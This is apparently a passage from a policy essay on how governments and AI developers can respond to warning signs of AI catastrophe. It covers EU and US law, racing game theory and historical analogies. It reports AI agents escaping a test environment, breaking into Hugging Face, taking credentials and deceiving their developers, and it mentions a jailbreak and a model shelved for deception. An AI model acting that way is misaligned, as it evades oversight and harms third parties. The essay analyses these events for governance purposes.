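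In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not send it the report the Act required. The Commission was entitled to that report but had no means of punishing a company for failing to send it.

The EU's AI Office can now obtain access to a model on the European market, evaluate it independently, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the office some documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal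 requests, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests to the leading developers included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

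The Act may not cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reads this exclusion alongside the Act's definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market". On that reading, a developer must run the safety tests and report incidents only once it has supplied the model in Europe. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation and that lawyers have not reached a clear consensus on how it applies to models still in testing.

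The Commission takes a much broader view. It holds that the duty to assess and reduce risks lasts "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may fall under the Act. In the memo *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written before any of these incidents, Pistillo (2025) found four possible readings of the Act that would cover models used only inside a company, but acknowledged that the exception for scientific research complicates them.

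The law firm Weil reads the Act more narrowly, with purely internal models generally outside it if they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. An agent that breaks into another company and takes credentials might not meet the second condition, since individuals may well have rights in what it finds there. But if the model came under the Act only by escaping, the Commission would have no authority until the harm had begun. GPT-5.6 Sol may be easier to bring under the Act than the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had begun releasing Sol in late June.

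Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, some of its strongest powers are poorly suited to this danger. For example, it cannot recall a model that nobody has bought. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut the model down and is using another. He suggested that regulators specify what they could require. His example, an order that a company keep its models off the internet until it has fixed a safety problem, would have been useful in June.

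The AI Office is also short of staff. It has 145 people, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. The office also faces political pressure. President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. These obstacles limit the office, but on paper Europe's position has changed a great deal. If a similar incident happened now, the Commission could demand an explanation and fine a company that refused to give one. It could also pass what it learned to Washington, because the Act permits confidentiality agreements with other countries.

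### China's emergency plan

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for "mass monitoring and prevention". They see this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risk seriously. The plan belongs to a system that has assigned responsibilities and mobilised resources for disasters since the early 2000s, so officials would not have to invent a chain of command in an AI emergency.

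More detailed guidance from September 2025 divides generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and sets out what developers should do before, during and after an emergency. Separate rules from 2023 require many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release. As part of the assessment, a developer must show that its model upholds "core socialist values".

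Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped, so a model that a Chinese company was still testing might attract little attention until it caused trouble. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches set thresholds. Europe's rules are more specific about the dangers of advanced models, but China has a better-established emergency response system. Listing AI does not give the people who run that system criteria for stopping a training run, and none of this gave Beijing power over a test in California.

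### The export controls of June 2026

No US law required developers to obtain a licence for an AI model. In his executive order of June 2, President Trump expressly declined to create such a requirement and called for a voluntary framework instead. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

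Ten days later the administration used an existing statute. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

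The supposed danger was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the models' safeguards. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) reports that Amazon had shared its findings about one with the administration. Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws. It also said that other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government did not publish a case that the danger was serious. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on June 30 that the department had lifted the controls. It began restoring access the next day.

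The order soon affected other companies. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6, then waited until July for permission to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls turned a voluntary arrangement into one that companies dared not refuse. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same.

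The American government's withdrawal of Mythos is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a government without a specific law has no response. On June 11, someone searching American law for a power to withdraw a dangerous AI model might well have found none. On the strict version, evidence of a serious flaw in Mythos could not then have been a warning to the government, at least if withdrawal was the only useful response. By the next evening, the government had withdrawn the model. A judgement that nobody has the authority to act can therefore be wrong because officials have not yet looked hard enough, or have not been frightened enough to stretch a law.

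### Does improvised authority count?

The June order meets most of the five conditions easily. Somebody in the government knew of the response. It was feasible, since it required only one letter, and it took effect within hours. Whether it was worth the disruption depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. If Anthropic's account is right, the order was not worth it, because the government disrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users over a capability that other models already offered.

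It is less clear whether the Commerce Department had the legal authority to act, because a court might have overruled it. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic complied and the department lifted the order within three weeks, so it remains unsettled whether such an order would survive a serious challenge. A legally doubtful order may be enough for a danger that will pass within days, but a permanent restriction would need a firmer legal basis.

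Improvised authority can therefore satisfy the criterion, but only for some dangers. An order about foreign access stops a company from offering a model to the world, but does much less about a model used only inside the company. If the Commerce Department had sent OpenAI the same letter in June, the company would have had to remove foreign staff from the tests, but its American employees could have continued them and the agents would still have escaped. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, notes that most existing and proposed rules do not apply to internal use, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began.

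Warnings about models that have already been published are another gap. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, because developers cannot recall the copies, export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

The government also had no reliable way of learning about the danger. It acted on a tip that nobody had required Amazon to provide. In June it improvised a way to give an order, but it still could not require anyone to report dangers to it. In July it depended on OpenAI to volunteer what its agents had done.

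Developers have little idea what to fix if they do not know what would lead to a ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds, and noted that the administration already had a bad relationship with Anthropic. The voluntary framework has not solved this. The administration reportedly completed it in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. A minor flaw in one company's model may therefore bring a harsher response than a serious flaw in another's. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

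### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several such statutes, but none is law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented the AI Kill Switch Act on July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, for models trained on at least $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

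Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the wrong problem. In her view, OpenAI switched off its safeguards and set up its test environment badly, without outside oversight. She also thinks its talk of models too powerful to contain served as advertising. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to third parties. Her account of the cause leaves out the agents' deception, but she is largely right about the switch. OpenAI could already have stopped its tests in June, so the bill's reporting requirement would probably have helped more than the switch.

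Three other proposals go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in what they add:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
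- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

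The SAFE AI Act fits the July incident best. Under it, evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard about the message board without waiting for a report, and Hugging Face would not have had to rely on a hacking law written for human intruders. The MONITOR Act would create a clear power to refuse a release, but that comes too late for a model that does its damage in testing. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028, too late for any danger that arrived sooner.

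### What companies can order themselves to do

A developer has all four powers over its own models. It sees the test results first, can look at any record it keeps, and can stop a project and discipline staff who continue it anyway. In September 2026 OpenAI used this authority to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

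Those test results were a warning to OpenAI on any version of the criterion. The company knew what they indicated, could respond at once and accepted the consequences. Its response did not require a regulator to stretch a law or anyone outside the company to be hurt first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #195* (November 2026), so the decision delayed OpenAI's next flagship by weeks rather than ending the line.

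The weakness of this arrangement is that the company also sets its own standards and decides whether to keep to them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines, according to KQED. A company can also have the authority to act and decide not to use it, as OpenAI did in June.

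## Responses that fail unless rivals take them too

A developer with full authority over its models may still decide not to stop, because its rivals would carry on. Stopping would delay the danger only a little, and the developer would give up its place in the market for almost no benefit.

In the earlier worked example, an alarming event raised the probability of a catastrophe, which would bring a loss of 100 units, to about 47 per cent. Halting development removed 90 per cent of the danger but brought a loss of 20. Suppose that five developers contribute equally to the danger and that each would lose 20 by halting. If all five halt, each one's expected loss falls from 47.1 to 24.7. If one halts alone, it removes only 18 per cent of the danger and its expected loss rises to 58.6. Even when the other four have halted, the fifth does better by continuing, because halting would reduce its expected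 loss from the catastrophe by only 8.5 and add a loss of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

If halting is the only response, the event meets the criterion for the five developers together but not for any of them alone. The five can act together only if they trust each other to keep an agreement, or if a government imposes the halt on all of them. An agreement may also be illegal, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. A developer may therefore be free to halt alone but forbidden to agree on a joint halt, even though only the joint halt would be worthwhile.

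### How the cost of disaster cancels

The developers in this example at least gain something from their own restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which they gain nothing, however terrible the disaster would be. Two players compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human intellectual work at superhuman speed. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but he expects the result to hold for larger numbers of players, including companies. The first player to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

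Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of it, and I is what the leader has to invest. π is the probability that the AGI is aligned. If it is not aligned, each player loses D in a global disaster, including the follower, which deployed nothing. Tan expects S to be close to zero because the winner would dominate the loser economically and militarily.

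A player deciding whether to lead compares the two payoffs. The first minus the second is (1 − 2S)πV − I, because the term with D is the same in both and cancels. Leading is therefore better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), whether the disaster would be a recession or the end of civilisation.

Suppose AGI is worth 25 to the leader and nothing to the follower, the leader invests 10, the chance of alignment is 80 per cent, and misalignment causes a disaster that lowers each player's payoff by 100. The leader's expected payoff is 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and the follower's is −20. Each player would rather lead than follow, although both would get zero if neither deployed. If the disaster lowers each payoff by 300 instead, the leader expects −50 and the follower −60, so leading is still better by 10.

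In this example, a player will race for any AGI worth more than 12.5. But deploying AGI has a positive expected payoff only if it is worth more than 37.5 when disaster means a loss of 100, or more than 87.5 when the loss is 300. Tan calls the range between the racing and deployment thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse. He contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so it has more reason to wait the more destructive a war would be.

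### Why a warning may speed up the race

Tan treats a warning shot as news that D is larger than the players had thought. If they think themselves equally safe, the news changes nothing. If each thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, the news gives both of them more reason to hurry. With S at zero, the advantage of leading becomes:

π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival))

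Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", meaning the harm that a player expects to prevent by keeping a less careful rival from deploying first. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), attributes much the same reasoning to Anthropic. If a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is about 80 per cent if it leads and only 60 per cent if anyone else does, it will expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

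The table applies those percentages to the example and makes two other changes to the assumptions. A positive number means the player prefers to lead.

| What the player believes | Advantage of leading if disaster costs 100 | Advantage of leading if disaster costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both have an 80% chance of alignment | 10 | 10 |
| Own chance is 80%, rival's is 60% | 30 | 70 |
| Own chance is 60%, rival's is 80% | −15 | −55 |
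| Both have 80%, but the leader alone owes another 100 after a disaster | −10 | −10 |
| Both have 80%, and the rival will wait as long as this player does | −10 | −50 |

A player that doubts its own safety more than its rival's will hold back, and a worse disaster makes it hold back more. An accident might therefore slow the company that had it, by giving it a reason to doubt itself, but persuade competitors that they had better win. In his September essay, Amodei urged every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A company that did so would stop assuming that it was the safest, and the premium would disappear. Tan counts Amodei among the people who justify racing by their superior safety. Amodei rejects that description in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that Anthropic's strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others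 build unsafe AI.

Tan's argument about warnings is also incomplete, because a warning can change π as well as D. The Hugging Face incident was mostly evidence about π, since it showed how far agents could stray from what their developers wanted. Unlike D, π does not cancel, because the winner gets the prize only if its AGI is aligned. If both players in the example cut their estimate of alignment from 80 to 40 per cent, the advantage of leading falls to zero. But this helps little when the prize is enormous. If AGI were worth 1,000 instead of 25, the estimate would have to fall to 1 per cent to remove the advantage.

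### What could make waiting worthwhile

Liability changes the result because only the leader pays it. Tan calculates that the liability would have to be 2D to make a player as cautious as someone who cared equally about both players. No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect it. He therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Smaller sums would still deter them somewhat. Ordinary liability law requires no such deposit, so it mainly discourages harms that the company and its victims would survive. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that new regulation should leave existing liability intact, and agrees with him that liability alone will not ensure safety.

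Sharing the prize would also work. In the example, leading has no advantage once the follower is guaranteed a quarter of AGI's value. Tan suggests a treaty that redistributes the winner's gains. His assumption that the winner takes everything is a forecast about AGI, not a description of today's market, where several companies sell models of similar ability. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are usually no more than a few months apart. While that lasts, a developer can survive coming second, and the pressure to race should be weaker than in Tan's model.

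The most important assumption is that the race has already started, so that the rival will deploy if the player does not. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose between caution and haste before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Similarly, in the last row of the table, a player who thinks a disaster would mean a loss of only 20 deploys, expecting to gain 6, but waits on learning that the loss would be 100. A warning can therefore make a great difference to players, but only if they expect their rivals to return their restraint rather than exploit it.

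Better monitoring would help developers find out which situation they are in. If a developer can verify that its rival is years from AGI, it can take its time. But Tan warns that a developer that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation, so he would combine monitoring with a shared prize.

### What developers did in 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The number of signatories later rose to 1,386, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress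 might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention the Hugging Face incident. In terms of the criterion, they thought slowing down alone was not worth it and a joint slowdown was not yet feasible.

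Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the modest request made so many signatures possible, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. By one count on the day of publication, though, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

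The companies' leaders also said they would like to slow down together. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him on the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). This is weak evidence against Tan's model, because a developer caught in the race Tan describes would also prefer that everyone slow down, and could say so without giving anything up.

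Some developers did stop work alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training. This is compatible with the model, because harm cancels out only when rivals share it, and much of this harm fell on OpenAI alone. Its agents had read its stored secrets and embarrassed it in front of its customers and regulators.

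Anthropic's delay is a harder case for Tan. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He said the main reasons were to improve security for the model's weights and to improve alignment, and that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice in such a close race, but he still described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

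Anthropic's delay of one training run will do very little to slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is low because Anthropic is not delaying the research that makes later models better.

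Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If developers kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, he estimates, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

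These figures measure only the time gained. The response's security and alignment improvements would make Anthropic's own model less dangerous even if no other company did anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, a possibility outsiders cannot easily check.

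### How one company's step can help the others

A developer might also act alone to make a joint response more likely. In the example with five developers, halting alone raised one company's expected loss by 11.5. But if the other four followed, the company would end up 22.4 better off than if all five carried on. Halting first is therefore a reasonable gamble if the chance that the others will follow because of it is at least about one in three. A much smaller step that added 1 to the company's expected loss and reduced no danger by itself would be worth taking if it raised the chance of a joint halt by 4.5 percentage points.

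Amodei argues that such steps do influence rivals. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July statement partly to help create common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for it before the government got involved. Small steps also give companies practice. A company that has tried a 14-day wait knows what the wait disrupts and how staff get around it, and outside evaluators can learn how to check that the company has kept its promise.

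Critics think Anthropic's steps are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pushes its competitors to advance capabilities as well as safety. If a rival responds to Anthropic's successes by spending more on its next model, the harm may outweigh the benefit of Anthropic's good example.

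Chinese developers will probably be harder to influence through job candidates. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would need a deal. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China they are serious. Amodei also wants the United States to seek agreement with China, but he will not risk letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline would not oblige either country to slow down.

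## Whether a warning can produce the response it lacks

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had an affordable replacement for the gases in refrigerators, and no country could stop the others from making them. Yet governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and within a decade production had fallen by more than 80 per cent.

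The strict version of the criterion counts only the responses available when a warning arrives. The main objection is that a warning often leads people to create a response. The worked example allowed for an actor who pays to search for a fix, but alarmed people can also pass laws, raise money and found institutions.

### The ozone layer, 1974 and 1985

In 1974, makers of deodorant and hairspray could respond by switching to pump sprays, and some did so quickly once customers became alarmed. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, other large companies followed, and the United States banned this use from 1978.

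CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that by the late 1970s scientists at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had identified several possible replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its estimate of the ozone loss from over 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation. So DuPont stopped funding the search that the 1974 warning had started.

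In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Governments acted before researchers established, in March 1988, that CFCs caused it. In March 1985 they signed a framework agreement in Vienna, which set no limits but gave negotiators a forum. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998.

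People still disagree about how much of the technical response existed by then. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. On this account, the technology came first and made the treaty possible. Dugoua (2023) tested the claim in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 promising replacements. She compared these counts with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone.

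Before 1987 there were few patents or articles on the replacements, and the numbers were not growing. After the protocol, patents rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 per cent. Patents climbed gradually rather than jumping as soon as governments signed, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished products until the treaty made them valuable.

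The two accounts can be reconciled. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but somebody still had to test whether they were toxic and make them work in real equipment. DuPont also expected the replacements to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so few customers would buy them while the old gases remained legal. Under the five conditions, the response was known and legal but only partly feasible, and no company could profit from it alone. The protocol solved the profit problem by imposing limits on all the producers in member countries and restricting trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont said it then spent $500 million on replacements over a few years, according to MIT Technology Review. Because cheaper replacements were expected, governments could agree to a complete ban in the 1990s.

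The CFC warnings produced much of the response they had lacked, but conditions were favourable. DuPont had backed international limits since September 1986, partly because it expected to earn more from the replacements than from CFCs, which had become a low-margin business. An AI company has no such reason to welcome a halt. The danger from CFCs also developed slowly enough to allow 13 years between the first warning and the treaty.

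### Sputnik and Three Mile Island

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Americans saw that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Much of the technical response already existed, and the army's rocket team launched an American satellite less than four months later. The response had lacked money and political support. Before Sputnik, the National Science Foundation had received far less than its founders wanted, but by 1959 its budget had tripled.

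Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958, which paid for student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Disputes over racial segregation and religious schools had blocked earlier bills for federal aid to education. Supporters of student aid had largely worked out a new proposal before Sputnik was launched, and the warning let them win votes for it by presenting it as a defence measure.

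But the education act was poorly matched to the danger, because a student who took out a loan in 1959 would not design a missile for years. The fear that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles also turned out to be wrong. Sputnik is good evidence that a warning can produce an enormous response, but much weaker evidence that the response will suit the danger. Sputnik also accelerated a race, which is what Tan fears from an AI warning.

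At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. In September 1977, a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had made the same mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened. The first incident was therefore a warning on any version of the criterion, because the company could have responded with little more than a letter, but it failed to do so.

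The second accident led to much more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already had the power to close plants, demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. By the end of 1979 the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect one another's plants. The institute was new, although most of the knowledge and authority had existed before the accident. AI companies could set up something similar fairly quickly, but they have no equivalent of the commission to deal with a company that ignores its inspectors.

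### A cheap response that governments left unused

Nate Soares drew a gloomier lesson from COVID-19. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), he used gain-of-function research as a test case. Some of this research makes viruses deadlier or more contagious in the laboratory, to help scientists predict how the viruses might evolve. In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to try to get governments to act sensibly about such risks, as practice for AI.

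It should have been relatively easy, because governments pay for much of the research, few people do it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. Scientists do not agree on whether that pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Soares thought the possibility was reason enough to act. By October 2022, he wrote, the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected AI to be much harder, because companies have enormous financial reasons to continue and the argument that AI will end in catastrophe is more abstract.

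His example, COVID-19, does not count against the strict version, because a response was available. The US government had paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, so officials knew how to stop paying for them. Governments did not use the available response after COVID-19, which undermines the hope that people will act on a warning as long as they can.

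The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Soares that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, so a single case is weak evidence. He tentatively suggested fixing computers before the year 2000 and banning biological weapons as successes. Other commenters added CFCs, chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg that found things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. For instance, chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, and industry could replace CFCs. Many people want AI, so these successes are less encouraging than their number suggests.

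Nuclear weapons are a better reply, because many governments have wanted them and few have them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and they could put pressure on allies that depended on them for protection. Neither superpower gave up its own weapons. An agreement in which the strongest countries stop everyone else would be much easier to reach than one that stops the leading AI developers.

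Evan Hubinger and another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, questioned the focus on governments. Both hoped that a warning shot would mainly influence AI companies, for example by helping advocates inside a company get safety techniques adopted. Events in the months after the Hugging Face incident fit their view fairly well, since OpenAI changed its monitoring and paused some training while Congress was still considering bills.

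### What happened to gain-of-function research

Soares's description of American policy is now out of date. In May 2024 the White House extended its special reviews to more of this research. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) attributed the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter limits. The deadlines in his order passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) found signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was still funding risky virus research.

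The United States Government (2026) finally issued the policy on July 20, 2026. It bars federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that would make a biological agent more harmful in any of several ways and could have serious consequences for society. Researchers whose work might cross that line need a review by an independent board before receiving federal money. Those who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. When NIH announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy* (2026), it called it the first explicit prohibition.

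The ban still falls far short of the worldwide one Soares had in mind. Stopping privately funded work would require a new statute, and other countries are free to continue. Researchers may also keep designing dangerous agents on a computer if no country or institution on a government list of concern is involved. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the policy's planned start date, but federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to finish their own rules. An earlier funding suspension applies in the meantime.

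Scientists disagree about whether the response is good. The American Society for Microbiology, in a statement quoted by CIDRAP, warned that the broad definitions could hinder work on future outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thought the result could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

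In August 2025, the supplement to If Anyone Builds It still described global gain-of-function research as largely unfettered, and suggested that the subject had become so politicised that reform might be harder than before the pandemic. In the United States, however, politicisation seems to have helped, since suspicion of the Wuhan laboratory gave politicians a reason to act. That makes it hard to credit the warning alone. Even if the warning was enough, American officials took more than six years to adopt a response they had already tried in 2014, and a danger from AI may not leave that much time.

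### Proposals that are ready

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation of why some alarms lead to laws. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood develop largely independently. Now and then a crisis or an election brings them together and opens a "policy window", when advocates who have spent years on a proposal can present it as the answer to the current problem. The window soon closes, sometimes because nobody has a workable proposal ready.

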